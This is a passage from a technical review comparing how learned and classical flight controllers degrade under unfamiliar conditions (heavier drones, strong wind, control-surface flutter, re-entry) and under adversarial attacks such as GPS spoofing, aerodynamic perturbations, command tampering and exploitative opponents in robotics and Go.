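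| Training | 260 g drone | 330 g drone | 440 g drone | 550 g drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 g only | 1.54 | 1.67 | crash | crash |
| 330 g only | 2.12 | 1.67 | 1.90 | crash |
| 440 g only | 1.97 | 1.67 | 1.78 | crash |
| 550 g only | 3.16 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| 250–500 g, randomized | 2.63 | 2.53 | 1.85 | 3.07 |
| 250–500 g, adapting | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.79 | 2.13 |

All four crashes happened on drones heavier than the one used in training. Lighter drones took longer, at worst twice as long, but never crashed. A tester who only reduced the mass would have seen performance decline gradually and missed the abrupt decline that came with increasing it.

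Flight time did not predict the crashes. The controller trained for the 260-gram drone flew the 330-gram drone exactly as fast as that drone's own controller, but crashed the 440-gram one. Throttle use was more informative, as the saturation model would suggest. The 440-gram controller spent 62% of its flight above four-fifths throttle on the lightest drone, 81% on the next and 94% on its own, and it crashed the heaviest. High throttle alone does not explain that crash, since the 550-gram controller completed the turn with the throttle above that level for 97% of the flight. Only one result is reported for each pairing, so repeat tests might change some of these outcomes.

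The randomized controller never crashed, even at 550 grams, 10% beyond its training range. But it was slower, because it flew the same way at every mass, and that way had to be safe for the heaviest drone. Ferede and colleagues' real racing drones also flew more slowly as randomization increased. The adapting controller avoided nearly all of this slowdown and stayed within 0.02 seconds of the specialist at every mass.

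The adapting controller then flew a real drone. Between runs, while the drone hovered, the team attached magnets that raised its mass from 330 to 440 and then 550 grams. At these three masses, it completed a seven-waypoint course in 2.68, 3.22 and 3.52 seconds, each within a quarter of a second of the simulated time. For the rotor fault, the team replaced one propeller with each of three smaller ones in turn, which gave about 30, 45 and 70% less thrust at a typical hovering power. The drone flew two courses with each, and all six flights succeeded.

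Completing two flights at a 70% loss is weak evidence, because a controller that crashed half the time would still complete both a quarter of the time. The loss is also measured on a different scale from the one in simulation, which is relative to maximum thrust. Zhou and colleagues report no real flights by the other controllers, so the randomized controller's fall at 60% in simulation can't be compared with a real-world result.

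### Wind beyond the training range

The wind study by Al Tasim and Sun seems at first to show the opposite result, with a learned controller's performance declining gently outside its training range while a classical controller's collapses. The aircraft is a simulated 2.59-kilogram quadrotor. The learned controller, trained in mean winds of 3 to 12 m/s, adds a correction to the commands of a conventional controller, which is used alone as the classical comparison. A separate network estimates the wind from the drone's motion and commands and passes the estimate to the learned controller.

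The table gives the average tracking error in metres. Each row up to 12 m/s covers 45 simulated flights per controller, and the last row covers 90. For the middle column, Al Tasim and Sun set the wind estimate to zero without retraining the network.

| Mean wind | Classical | Learned, wind estimate zeroed | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 m/s | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 8 m/s | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
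| 10 m/s | 1.48 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 12 m/s | 2.74 | 1.68 | 1.03 |
| 13–15 m/s | 5.19 | not tested | 1.30 |

The learned controller's error grew by 0.27 metres between 10 and 12 m/s, and by the same amount between 12 m/s and the last row, which centres on 14 m/s. The error therefore did not visibly jump when the wind exceeded the training range. But the sweep ended before the learned controller failed. In the saturation model, error rises in a straight line until control is lost, so a smooth rise up to 15 m/s does not rule out an abrupt failure at 17 or 20 m/s. The simulator also capped wind at 20 m/s, which made the last steps milder than labelled, and Al Tasim and Sun limit their headline figure to the capped conditions.

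The classical controller's average error hides a few flights in which it failed by going far off course. Its error exceeded 15 metres in five of the 90 flights and reached 47 metres in the worst, compared with 3.8 metres for the learned controller. At one turbulence level, the classical controller's mean error was 4.40 metres and its median was 2.18 metres. Error grew moderately in most flights and sharply in a few, so the average rose more smoothly than the error in the flights that failed.

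Al Tasim and Sun trace those losses to the design of the conventional controller. It has no integral term, so it pushes back against a steady wind only after the drone has drifted. It also limits the commanded tilt to 35 degrees, which caps the sideways force. With the mass and drag they give, that tilt balances a relative wind of about 28 m/s. A drone flying upwind meets the wind's speed plus its own, and the worst losses came on a survey pattern with long upwind legs.

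Two features of the comparison favour the learned controller. The classical controller lacked an integral term, which is common in practice and would have removed much of the steady drift. The learned correction is also applied to thrust and torque after the tilt limit, so it may have had more force available. Al Tasim and Sun attribute much of the 75% difference in error to the collapse of the classical controller, and describe their own result as graceful degradation rather than mastery of stronger winds.

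The gentle decline also depends on the wind estimate. At 12 m/s, the learned controller's error rose from 1.03 to 1.68 metres when the estimate was set to zero. Estimates of wind direction became more accurate in stronger wind, because the drone has to lean further and its lean gives more information about the wind. Other faults, such as damage that also makes the drone lean, might not improve the estimate in this way.

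### A fault of a different kind

Conditions can also differ in kind from those in training. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) simulated a small fixed-wing aircraft following a looping path in gusty wind. They trained controllers with a rudder or aileron stuck at up to half its full deflection. The controllers received the location and position of the stuck surface as inputs, so they did not have to diagnose the fault.

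The two test sets each had 1,000 simulated flights. In the first, a control surface stuck as it had in training, but sometimes at intermediate positions that training had not included. In the second, the surface fluttered for 1 to 10 seconds, jumping to a new position every 0.2 to 1 second. No controller was trained on flutter.

Marquis and Farhood tested a plain network and two designs with a hypernetwork, a second network that adjusts the main network's internal values to suit the fault. The plain network coped with a stuck rudder, and its peak error, the furthest it strayed from the path in each flight, averaged 11.6 metres. With a fluttering rudder, that average rose to 79.4 metres, and the worst flight strayed 160 metres. The hypernetwork designs' average peak errors rose from just under 10 metres with a stuck rudder to 19 and 20 metres with a fluttering one. The three designs' averages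 were within two metres of each other on stuck rudders, so that test alone showed little of the difference that appeared under flutter.

Training exposure may partly explain this. The aircraft has two ailerons and one rudder, so aileron faults came up twice as often in training as rudder faults. The plain network's average peak error under aileron flutter was only 11 to 15 metres. Some flutter also moved the surface beyond the half-deflection limit used in training, so some of the test faults were somewhat larger than those in training as well as new in kind.

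The aircraft sometimes recovered from large errors. In one flight the plain network let it climb nearly 40 metres too high. In another the aircraft gained height and overcorrected a turn, but returned to the path once the rudder worked again. Whether such a flight counts as a failure depends on what is near the aircraft.

In the same experiment, performance also differed abruptly between versions of one controller. The versions had different values of a setting that determines how freely the hypernetwork can alter the main network. At values of 8, 16, 32 and 64, the average peak error under rudder flutter was 61, 31, 22 and 20 metres. At 48, the peak error exceeded 150 metres. An unlucky training run could explain this, but a developer who had tested 32 and 64 would have had no reason to expect such a large error at 48.

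### What wider training and adaptation change

The rotor sweep suggests that wider training moves the transition point without removing it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026) compares narrow and wide training on a simulated 1.6-tonne spacecraft. The spacecraft steers with two tail flaps and a set of thrusters as it descends from 93 to 10 kilometres and slows from about 7,400 to 150 m/s. The classical baseline is an industry-standard PID controller whose gains change with speed and air pressure.

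The best learned controller trained only under nominal conditions scored higher than the PID controller in those conditions. But it was much less robust than the PID controller to a different starting attitude, and Fabisch and colleagues could not guarantee its stability even a short way from the starting attitude used in training. It was also less robust to changes in the spacecraft's mass distribution.

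With slower flaps, the order reversed. Flap bandwidth, a measure of how quickly the flaps respond, was normally 30 radians per second. Below 14, the PID controller's performance dropped sharply, while the learned controller's degraded less. Fabisch and colleagues suspect that the random variation added to commands during training had prepared the learned controller for flaps that did not respond exactly as commanded. If so, a controller may tolerate conditions its developers never meant to cover, and its training ranges will not fully predict where it fails.

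The team then varied the mass by up to 20%, the moments of inertia by 10%, each starting angle by 5 degrees, and the flap bandwidth during training. On 100 random combinations, the learned controllers from three training runs completed 98, 99 and 100% of descents. Hybrids that add a learned correction to the PID controller completed 93 or 94%, and the PID controller alone completed 79%. The team had picked each learned controller from many saved versions by its worst result on a smaller test set. This is a sensible way to choose for robustness, but the PID controller did not benefit from it.

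The PID controller was typically more accurate than the purely learned controllers, but less robust. Its median error in angle of attack was 0.05 degrees, about half of theirs, but its 98th-percentile error was 2.96 degrees, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 degrees for the learned controllers. Slow flaps probably account for many of its 21 failures in 100 test cases. Flap bandwidth ranged from 12 to 30 radians per second, so about 11 cases should have fallen below 14.

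These tests covered only the range the team had declared in advance. They show that wide training can remove failures inside a range, but they don't show what happens at its edge. Flap speed may be an exception. The team found that very slow flaps made learning much harder, and for at least some runs it trained only on bandwidths of 25 to 30 while still testing down to 12. If the best controllers came from such runs, they worked with flaps less than half as fast as any in their training.

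Eschmann and colleagues combined very wide training with adaptation, and their real drones' performance declined gradually as far as the team pushed them. Flying a figure-eight in 5.5 seconds instead of 10 requires more than three times the acceleration, but the drones' average tracking error rose only from 0.11 to 0.20 metres. The team pushed some of the small drones harder, and these remained stable even though they overshot so much that the figure-eight was barely recognisable. The team held the larger drones back to avoid crashing them, so their transition points are unknown.

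Outdoors, a larger drone showed no signs of instability while flying at more than 15 m/s relative to the air, in a 7 m/s wind with gusts of 10 m/s. With a 600-gram payload it could still follow a path, and with 1.2 kilograms it could hover. The controller also flew with mixed propellers, although every simulated drone in its training had four matching ones.

Eschmann and colleagues simulated a drone whose thrust was 12 times its weight, although no drone in training had exceeded 5 times. It flew with a large height error but stayed under control, and it tracked very well once they limited its thrust to the training range. Too much thrust is a safer departure from training than too little, because the surplus reduced accuracy here and in the tests with lighter drones, while a shortage can make recovery impossible.

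A controller that adapts in flight can become less accurate if its adaptation stops. Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation*, trained a quadrotor controller that continually updates a mathematical model of the disturbance acting on it. In simulation, its average error was 3 to 4 centimetres with updates and 37 to 43 with them switched off. On a small real drone exposed to wind, a swinging payload or air rebounding from a nearby surface, the error was 6 to 9 centimetres with updates and 11 to 15 without.

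Those gaps somewhat overstate the benefit of adaptation. The controller had trained with a correct disturbance model as an input, so freezing that input gave it false information, which is worse than never having relied on the model. The gaps still show how much an adapting controller can lose if adaptation stops working.

After every update, the method also forces the disturbance model back into the range used in training. If a disturbance were too large or complex for that range, the controller would receive the nearest permitted description instead of an accurate one. Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas did not study that case. They also warn of bursting, a known problem in adaptive control in which a steady system suddenly begins to swing widely, although they saw none in their experiments.

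The rotor sweep is the only one of these experiments in which a randomized controller crosses its transition point. It supports the view that wider training moves the point but does not remove it. The other experiments are consistent with that view, but they stopped too soon or tested too few levels to confirm it.

### Learned and classical controllers compared

Classical controllers also fail abruptly, as the wind and re-entry studies show, but they may have an advantage because they do not depend on a training set. Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* by flying simulated quadrotors through surroundings that were new to a learned controller.

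The learned controller is a planner that repeatedly simulates 1,024 possible command sequences and combines the best. A neural network trained in one environment generates the sequences. A second version uses no learning and draws them from a simple bell curve instead. The classical controller computes a collision-free path to the goal in advance and follows it.

Ward and colleagues trained and tuned the controllers in one small and one large environment, and tested each in a new environment of similar size. The small environments, Block and Pillars, were artificial. The large ones, Tunnels and Chamber, came from scans of an underground robotics course. The table gives the percentage of 100 flights that reached the goal.

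| Controller | Block (familiar) | Pillars (new) | Tunnels (familiar) | Chamber (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner | 100 | 71 | 88 | 76 |
| Same planner, no learning | 98 | 93 | 90 | 78 |
| Classical path follower | 100 | 94 | 93 | 86 |
| Switching controller | 99 | 92 | 92 | 84 |

(At one point Ward and colleagues write 93% for the learned planner in the Tunnels, but their table and their other comparisons fit 88%.)

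In the small environments, the learned planner lost 29 percentage points and the unlearned version lost 5, so the learned proposals probably caused most of the drop. In the large environments, both versions lost 12 points and the classical controller lost 7, which suggests that the Chamber was harder for this kind of planner. But each figure is based on 100 flights, so the 5-point difference between those drops could easily be chance. Neither pair of environments is graded by severity, so the results cannot show whether the decline between them is gradual or abrupt.

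The classical controller was reliable but slow. In the Chamber, its successful flights took an average of 133 seconds, compared with 38 for the learned planner. It also optimised the entire route, whereas the planners optimised only a short way ahead. Part of its advantage therefore comes from flying more cautiously and planning further ahead, which a learned controller could also do.

The results of Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas support the same conclusion. They compared their learned controller with model predictive control, a classical method that repeatedly optimises a short stretch of future flight using equations of motion. In simulation, their controller had the lowest error, at 3.2 to 4.1 centimetres. The classical method had an error of 3.5 to 5.9 centimetres when given an adaptive disturbance model similar to theirs, and two earlier learned controllers had errors of 10 to 15 centimetres.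 The ranking matched the accuracy of each controller's disturbance estimate more closely than it matched the split between learned and classical controllers. On the real drone the gaps were smaller, and the classical method's error was between those of the two earlier learned controllers under all three disturbances.

A designer can also use both kinds of controller. The switching controller in the underground tests measures how much its surroundings differ from the training environment, and switches from the learned planner to the classical path follower when the difference passes a threshold. In the Chamber, it reached the goal in 84% of flights and took 51 seconds on average, compared with 86% and 133 seconds for the classical controller.

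Fabisch and colleagues similarly propose that their hybrid spacecraft controller detect unfamiliar conditions and turn off its learned correction. The timing of the switch matters as much as the detection. Ward and colleagues suggest that their switching controller performed slightly worse than the classical one either because it misjudged some surroundings or because it often switched close to obstacles or in difficult states of motion. A classical controller that takes over in such a state may already be outside the region from which it can recover.

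## How learned controllers degrade under adversarial conditions

An adversary searches for the conditions a controller handles worst, so a controller that copes with random disturbances may still fail against deliberate ones of the same size. How it fails depends largely on where the adversary acts.

An observation adversary falsifies the data the agent receives, while the aircraft itself responds normally to commands. Its budget is the distance, speed or angle by which the data may be wrong. A dynamics adversary changes how the aircraft responds by altering the aerodynamic forces on it or the commands sent to its motors. Its budget is the range within which each force or command may vary. An opponent affects the agent only by flying in the same airspace, so its budget is whatever its own aircraft can do within the rules. Almost all the evidence on these adversaries comes from simulation.

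### False positions in shared airspace

Zongo and colleagues simulated delivery drones flying along two routes of about 10 kilometres that cross and later merge. Each drone gets its own position from GPS and learns the others' positions from their broadcasts, which also rely on GPS. One source of interference can therefore falsify every position a drone uses.

Each second, with probability R, a false picture replaces the true one. It can change each aircraft's apparent position by up to 60 metres along each horizontal axis, its speed by 2 m/s and its heading by 5 degrees. Sixty metres is at the upper end of the errors that reflections from buildings cause in cities. Because both positions in a pair can be wrong, two drones 80 metres apart may appear to be 200 metres apart. The study counts any approach within 100 metres as a near-collision, so these errors are large enough to hide one.

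The adversary chooses the false picture using the agent's value function, a network that estimates the total future reward from any traffic picture. For a small change in one entry, the estimate changes by roughly the slope times the change. The adversary therefore gets the lowest estimate by moving every entry by its full allowance, in whichever direction lowers the value:

lowest value ≈ value of true picture − sum over all entries of (allowance × size of slope)

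Suppose the estimate falls by 0.02 for each metre of distance lost and by 0.1 for each m/s of speed changed. Allowances of 60 metres and 2 m/s then lower it by 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4.

This first-order formula ignores curvature. If the slopes change smoothly, its error is at most proportional to the square of the budget, so halving the budget cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. The value network in the experiments consists of flat pieces, and its slopes jump where the pieces join. The formula is exact when every change the budget allows stays within one piece, and a weaker guarantee applies otherwise. A more basic limitation is that the picture with the lowest value does not necessarily lead to the most dangerous command.

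Zongo and colleagues first trained an ordinary controller on accurate data. They then trained a copy on data corrupted at rates of up to 50%, with two added penalties. The first penalised the copy for making different decisions on accurate and corrupted versions of the same data, and the second for departing from the ordinary controller's decisions on accurate data. Both penalties were necessary. Without the second, near-collisions were common even on accurate data, and without the first, they rose sharply once the corruption rate passed about 50%.

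The team ran 100 simulated episodes at each corruption rate. The ordinary controller had almost no near-collisions up to R = 25%, but about 18 per episode at R = 95%. The robust controller had almost none up to R = 35% and about 5 per episode at R = 95%. Above those rates, each further 10 percentage points of corruption added an average of about 2.6 near-collisions per episode for the ordinary controller and 0.8 for the robust one.

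Adversarial training therefore delayed the rise in near-collisions and made it less steep, whereas domain randomization only delayed the drop in Zhou and colleagues' rotor tests. But the robust controller's near-collisions began to rise at 35%, well inside the range it had trained on. The experiment compared the robust controller only with an ordinary one, so it doesn't show whether training on simple random noise would have worked as well.

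### What a linear bound leaves open

Zongo and colleagues also prove that the expected loss of reward grows at most in proportion to R. The proof starts from B, a cap on how much the agent's decisions differ between the true and false pictures. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent would choose each action with the same probability under both. One corrupted decision then costs at most Qmax × √(2B) on average, where Qmax is the largest possible size of the total future reward. A fraction R of future decisions are corrupted, and adding up their costs gives

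expected loss ≤ R × γ ÷ (1 − γ) × Qmax × √(2B)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is how much a reward one second from now counts relative to an immediate one. The result assumes that corruption occurs independently in each second, that rewards are bounded, and that B holds on average.

Near-collisions could still rise sharply within the bound, because it limits their number at each value of R but not how fast that number rises as R increases. If the bound were 20 × R near-collisions per episode, for example, a controller could have none up to R = 35% and seven at R = 36%, where the limit would be 7.2.

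The bound may also be too loose to be useful. The experiments used γ = 0.99, so γ ÷ (1 − γ) is 99. If B were 0.01, the bound at R = 35% would be 4.9 times Qmax, although the loss can never exceed twice Qmax. At that rate, the bound would rule out some possible losses only if B were below about 0.0017.

The bound also applies to reward, while the safety measure counts approaches within 100 metres. The penalty in the reward formula rises from 0.08 points at 101 metres to 1.08 points at 100 metres, so a small error in spacing can cause a large loss of reward.

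The measured curves probably start flat because a drone has repeated chances to correct a mistake. Two drones crossing at right angles, each flying at 20 m/s, approach each other at 28 m/s. They detect each other at 500 metres and make one decision per second, so they have about 14 seconds before they are within 100 metres. In a simplified encounter, suppose a drone makes 15 decisions and has a near-collision only if at least eight of them rest on false data. The middle column below gives the chance of that when each second's data are corrupted independently. The right-hand column gives the chance when the data are either false throughout the encounter or true throughout.

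| Corruption rate R | Independent each second | Same throughout the encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 25% |
| 35% | 11% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 89% | 65% |

Both columns have the same average share of false data. With independent corruption, errors do little harm until they outnumber the correct readings, and then the risk rises steeply. With persistent corruption, even a small share of false data is unsafe, and at R = 25% the risk is more than ten times as high as with independent corruption.

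In real GPS attacks, the false position tends to persist, drift smoothly and stay physically plausible. Zongo and colleagues did not test such attacks, and they expect their robust controller's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. Their figure of 35% therefore applies to errors that come and go at random from one second to the next, not to false GPS data in general.

### Attacks that differ from those in training

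*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) mainly tests how controllers handle false position data. A simulated drone flies to a goal among moving obstacles while a constant offset shifts its reported position for the whole mission. None of the controllers was trained against this kind of attack.

The new method succeeded in 99 to 100% of missions at every traffic density. The best of the other controllers built for robustness succeeded in 20 to 24%. An ordinary controller without robustness training did better than that but much worse than the new method. Training the other robust controllers against one kind of interference had apparently made them less able to handle another.

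"Success" here means reaching the goal within 500 steps. A drone that runs out of time fails, even if it never comes near an obstacle. The low scores therefore show that the robust controllers navigated badly when given a false position, but not that they collided more often.

In their new method, Panda and colleagues start with a controller trained against an adversary that interferes with its actions, then expose it to false observations of gradually increasing strength. At each stage they monitor its temporal-difference errors, the gaps between its value estimate at one step and the sum of the reward it then receives and its estimate at the next step. They adjust the value estimates to keep the distribution of these errors close to that of the previous stage. This is meant to keep the estimates usable as the observations get worse, whatever the cause.

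The team raised the strength in steps of 0.25, and found that steps of 1 or 2 gave lower and less stable rewards under spoofing. They also compared versions saved at three strengths, in a test with a constant position offset and eight obstacles, and favoured the one that avoided conflicts most consistently. The attack was new to the controller's training, but the evidence for choosing that version came partly from similar attacks. A test on an attack used for neither training nor selection would be stronger evidence.

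The team also proves that the loss under a new attack is limited if the attack produces temporal-difference errors similar to those in the last training stage. A developer can check that condition only by measuring the new attack's effects, so the proof offers little assurance about untried attacks.

A second attack varied over time and acted only near obstacles. It made the drone appear further from the nearest obstacle than it was, altering its apparent position by up to 8 metres and its apparent velocity by up to 2 m/s. Most controllers still reached the goal, so the success rate barely distinguished them and did not show the attack's effect on safety margins. The new method's median flight took up to 22% fewer steps than that of the best competing robust method, and it had the smallest gap between apparent and true clearance.

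Another response to unknown attacks is to switch between several robust controllers. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025), a selection algorithm keeps trying the controllers and favours those whose value estimates the attack has recently disturbed least. This gave shorter paths and more conflict-free flights than single robust controllers. The method still needs at least one controller that can handle the attack, and enough time to find it.

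### Correcting the data or overriding the command

Developers can also protect a finished controller without retraining it. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two ways to do this for delivery drones, using a controller trained only on accurate data. GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation systems such as GPS.

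Observation filtering and action filtering both start by working out the most dangerous traffic consistent with the received data. If each position may be wrong by 42 metres along an axis, the calculation moves each pair of drones up to 84 metres closer together along that axis and assumes that they are closing faster than reported. Observation filtering gives the controller this worst case as its input and carries out the resulting command. Action filtering leaves the controller's input unchanged and checks its command against a hand-written safety rule, much as a safety trip does in flight tests. The rule combines separation and closing speed into a safety margin, and permits a command only if the margin one second later will be at least 80% of its present value. If the command breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one.

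Observation filtering cut near-collisions by about 90% on average, while action filtering made no measurable difference. The table gives near-collisions per episode with and without observation filtering, from 100 episodes at each level. Here R is the intensity of a continuous error, not the probability of a false picture, so at R = 50% every reading is wrong by half the full amount.

| Intensity R | Unfiltered | Observation filtering |
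|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 35% | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

With accurate data, the near-collision rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 when the filter was used. That is an increase from only two near-collisions to eight, which could be chance. But the same problem appeared with a more pessimistic setting, and it has a plausible cause, since drones that react to nonexistent dangers can get in each other's way.

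The unfiltered controller's counts rise unevenly and stay below one per episode, whereas the ordinary controller in the earlier study reached about 18 at R = 95%. Both studies used the same limits on position and speed errors, but the adversary in the filtering study chose errors that would hide danger instead of lowering the value estimate, and it could not alter headings. The damage therefore depends on more than the size of the budget, and an evaluator also has to report how the adversary chose its errors.

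Zongo and Wei attribute the difference between the filters to their time horizons. The controller had learned to resolve conflicts over many seconds, while the safety rule looked only one second ahead. When a command broke the rule, the filter interrupted a manoeuvre that would probably have worked. At its most pessimistic setting, the filter overrode nearly every command even when the data were only slightly degraded, and this did not improve safety. When the team gave closing speed the greatest weight in the rule, the filtered controller did worse than the unfiltered one.

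This doesn't show that overriding commands is always ineffective. The team wrote the rule by hand and added it after training, and the rule could correct the drone only by changing its speed in fixed steps. Action filtering can also come with a formal guarantee that observation filtering lacks, because a controller given correct observations may still choose a bad action.

Observation filtering also needs a realistic estimate of the possible error. When the filter assumed only 10% of the full error, near-collisions stayed high at intensities of 25% and above. An adversary that could falsify headings might defeat the filter by making a head-on approach look like a crossing. Zongo and Wei did not test the filter on the adversarially trained controller, so it is unknown whether combining the two protections works better than using either alone.

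### Changes to the aircraft's response

A dynamics adversary leaves the data accurate but makes the aircraft behave differently than it did in training. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained such an adversary against a path-following controller. The simulated aircraft weighs 4.9 kilograms and flies looping paths in steady winds of 3 to 7 m/s with added gusts.

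The adversary could change six aerodynamic coefficients every 0.04 seconds, within limits the team took from flight data. These coefficients determine the forces and turning moments on the aircraft. Based on the aircraft's own coefficients, the largest pitching disturbance was equivalent to moving the elevator by about 10 degrees, and the largest rolling disturbance to moving the ailerons by about 15 degrees. The adversary could move the pitching disturbance from one extreme to the other in about an eighth of a second.

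The table gives average errors in metres over 1,000 flights. The random disturbances had the same limits as the adversarial ones. The classical controller switches between settings designed for different parts of the path.

| Controller and measure | Random disturbances | Adversarial disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, mean error | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Learned, largest error in a flight | 6.50 | 8.02 |
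| Classical, mean error | 4.98 | 5.96 |
| Classical, largest error in a flight | 9.90 | 12.12 |

The adversary raised the learned controller's largest error by 23% and the classical controller's by 22%. The learned controller was more accurate under both kinds of disturbance, but it was no less sensitive to the adversary.

These modest increases fit the saturation model. The learned controller's commands were at their limits no more than about 0.02% of the time, so when the adversary pushed the aircraft off its path, the controller nearly always had capacity left to correct. But Marquis and colleagues tested only one budget. The adversary was already mostly at its limits, so a larger budget would have meant larger disturbances, and errors might have grown steeply once the controls saturated.

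The team separately compared controllers trained against an adversary with controllers trained on random disturbances. After 500 rounds of training, the largest error per flight averaged 6.46 metres for the adversarially trained controllers and 8.81 metres for the others. The difference was greater in the worst flights. The adversarially trained controllers rarely strayed more than 15 metres, while the others occasionally strayed 25 metres. After only 100 rounds, the adversarially trained controllers did worse than the others, averaging 10.85 metres, probably because they had not yet learned to fly well and the adversary was already making the task harder.

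The test adversary in that comparison was trained against a classical controller, so it was equally unfamiliar to every learned controller. But it was not trained to exploit their particular weaknesses, and an adversary trained against one of them might cause larger errors.

Adversarial training doesn't always prepare a controller for unfamiliar dynamics better than randomization does. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) trained simulated quadrotors to carry payloads of up to 0.25 kilograms on cables up to half a metre long, then tested them with a 0.5-kilogram payload, a one-metre cable and random forces up to twice as strong as in training.

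An ordinary controller crashed in 40% of flights. One trained against an adversary, by the same general method that Marquis and colleagues used, crashed in 25%, and one trained with domain randomization in 12%. Kim and Sreenath's own method had no crashes. It combines both approaches by varying the simulator and choosing the difficult versions more often:

weight of a simulator version ∝ starting weight × e^(−β × expected reward in that version)

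A larger β puts more weight on the versions in which the controller does worst. A limit on the total shift in weights stops training from concentrating on a few extreme cases. The method also makes value estimates more pessimistic by giving extra weight to bad outcomes at each step.

Zero crashes in 20 test flights is still consistent with a true crash rate above 10%. Among flights that did not crash, the new method's average tracking error rose from 7.6 centimetres in familiar conditions to 9.4 in the test, while the ordinary controller's rose from 7.5 to 18.2. Leaving out crashed flights makes the ordinary controller's decline look more gradual than it was.

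An adversary can also alter commands after the controller issues them. The controller then receives accurate data and issues a reasonable command, but the aircraft carries out a different one. In *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026), attacks added an error to one or more of a simulated quadrotor's four commands: pitch, roll, thrust, and a gain that scales its overall speed. In the simulator's units, the error could reach 4 for pitch, 1 for roll, 5 for thrust and 15 for gain, and last for 90 to 150 seconds. A combined attack altered all four commands by up to 1, for at most 60 seconds. The table gives the percentage of missions completed.

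| Altered command | Ordinary controller | Hardened against sensor attacks | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18 | 25 | 95 |
| Roll | 19 | 23 | 94 |
| Thrust | 61 | 68 | 97 |
| Gain | 64 | 85 | 94 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 67 |

Hardening against false sensor data helped only a little, which again suggests that robustness to one attack carries over poorly to another. The combined attack did the most damage, even though it was shorter than the single attacks and its limit for each command was no higher. Testing one command at a time would therefore have badly underestimated the risk, because the failure boundary depends on all four commands together.

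ASGARD places a small extra network between the controller and the motors. The first version learns to repair altered commands using full information about the attack. A second version learns to imitate the first using only the drone's recent movements and actions. When Salehi and Pattabiraman trained the system on gain attacks alone, it completed 81% of missions under roll attacks and 96% under thrust attacks, but only 44% under pitch attacks.

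Changing commands worked well here, although it had failed in the study of false GPS data. In that study, the controller based its decision on false data, and a simple rule had to find a better decision. In ASGARD's case, the original decision was sound, and the extra network only has to recover it. An adversary that could alter commands after the extra network had repaired them would bypass this protection.

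### Opponents that learn to win

An opponent can defeat an agent without tampering with its data or its aircraft. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with simulated humanoid robots in contests such as wrestling and blocking a runner. The targeted robots had learned by playing against copies of themselves, which should have exposed them to strong opponents. The team stopped each robot's learning, then trained a new opponent solely to beat it.

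The new opponents often won without playing the game in any normal sense. In one contest the opponent never stood up, and the runner fell over while trying to pass it. When the team hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner did much better against this opponent, though worse against normal ones. The opponent's strange posture had produced observations that the runner hadn't learned to handle. Retraining the runner against this opponent fixed that weakness, but the team could then train another opponent that exploited a new one.

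Go provided a harder test because its best programs were already far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading program, at superhuman settings. In the best-known attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones and doesn't respond in time when the ring is in danger of capture. Human experts learned to win with the same attack without computer help.

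KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defence, mostly with variations on the same ring strategy.

The Go results show why an opponent's general skill is a poor measure of severity. KataGo's win rate against ordinary players would have stayed high up to and beyond the level of the best humans. The adversaries that beat it were not strong players in general, so a plot of win rate against general skill would not have revealed the weakness. A better measure is the effort spent training an opponent against the frozen agent. Plotting win rate against that effort would show how hard the agent is to exploit and whether its defences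 fail gradually or all at once.

Published tests of this kind on air-combat agents are hard to find. Marquis and colleagues cite earlier work that used adversarial training to plan paths in air combat, but that work used the adversary to help train the agent, not to attack a finished one. Having an agent play against copies of itself or a fixed set of opponents is not an adequate substitute, since the robots and Go programs had also practised extensively against themselves.

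The consequences of such an exploit would depend on what the agent controls. Sun and Tan's tactical agent relies on a conventional controller to fly the aircraft, so an unusual opponent would be more likely to make it lose the fight than lose control. The racing networks of Pasumarti and colleagues handle both tactics and flying, so a rival on a strange path could in principle disrupt both, much as the runner fell over without being tackled. A test would therefore have to record losses of control separately from defeats, and limit the opponent to manoeuvres that a real aircraft could fly.

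## How to estimate where the transition lies

Most of the tests described so far show only that performance dropped somewhere between two severities. A few standard statistical methods can locate the drop more precisely. The tester has to define failure before flying, because a stricter or looser definition shifts the whole curve of failure rate against severity, and a team that chooses the definition afterwards can put the transition almost anywhere.

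### What counts as a failure

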